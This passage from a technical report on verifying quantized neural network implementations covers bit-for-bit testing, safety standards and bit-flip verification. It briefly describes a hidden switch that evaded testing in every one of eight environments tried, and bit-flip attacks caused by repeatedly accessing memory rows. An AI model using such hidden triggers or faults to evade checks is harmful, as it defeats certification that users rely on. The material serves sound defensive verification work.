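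5. Run the device and the reference on the same inputs and compare every layer's output bit for bit. Include test images, failed attacks, inputs with extreme values and inputs whose sums fall on rounding thresholds.
6. Repeat the comparison for every processor type and batch size in use. After any mismatch, correct the program or the reference and return to step 3.

Passing step 5 does not prove that the two programs are equal. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible MNIST-sized images. If the programs disagreed on one image in a million, 10,000 random tests would miss the difference 99% of the time. An attacker would look for the images on which they disagree. Testing in different environments has a similar problem. None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried activated the hardest switch they built.

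Testing small parts exhaustively gives much stronger evidence. An activation function with an 8-bit input has 256 cases. The scaling step takes a 32-bit sum, so it has about 4.3 billion cases per scale, which a modern processor can test quickly. QA-IBP uses the same scale in nearly every layer, so few scales need testing. The sums have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, so the argument that they are correct relies on the register check and on the compiler having connected each weight to the right input.

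A full proof would have to compare the compiled code with the certified equations. Researchers have started to apply software verification to floating-point networks, treating them as ordinary programs, usually in C. This should be easier for integer code, whose results don't depend on the order of additions.

### Safety standards and hardware faults

Safety standards also have to address how a trained model is implemented. SAE ARP6983, developed jointly with EUROCAE as ED-324, covers machine learning in aviation, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Drafts of the aviation standard distinguish between exact and approximate replication of the trained model. Exact replication is a realistic goal for an integer network. The robustness certificate carries over to an approximate copy only if there is a bound on the difference between its scores and the trained model's that holds over the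 whole input box, as in the m − 2δ argument.

Even an exact implementation can stop matching its certificate if the hardware changes a stored bit. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-bit weight of 85 that becomes −43 when its sign bit flips. A sign-bit flip always moves an 8-bit weight by 128 steps, or 2 in the Q2.6 format, which is far more than rounding does. Attackers can cause bit flips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

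Their tool, BFAVerifier, checks whether a network's answer stays the same despite such flips, by default in one parameter at a time. It first replaces the parameter with a range of possible values and computes bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose, it uses mixed-integer programming. The first stage was up to 30 times faster than checking every altered network separately, and the tests included networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons. However, BFAVerifier assumes that only the parameters are quantized and that the arithmetic is floating-point, so its guarantee doesn't directly apply to an integer device. Regularly checking the hash of the stored weights during use would detect flips in those weights, but not in activations or the processor.
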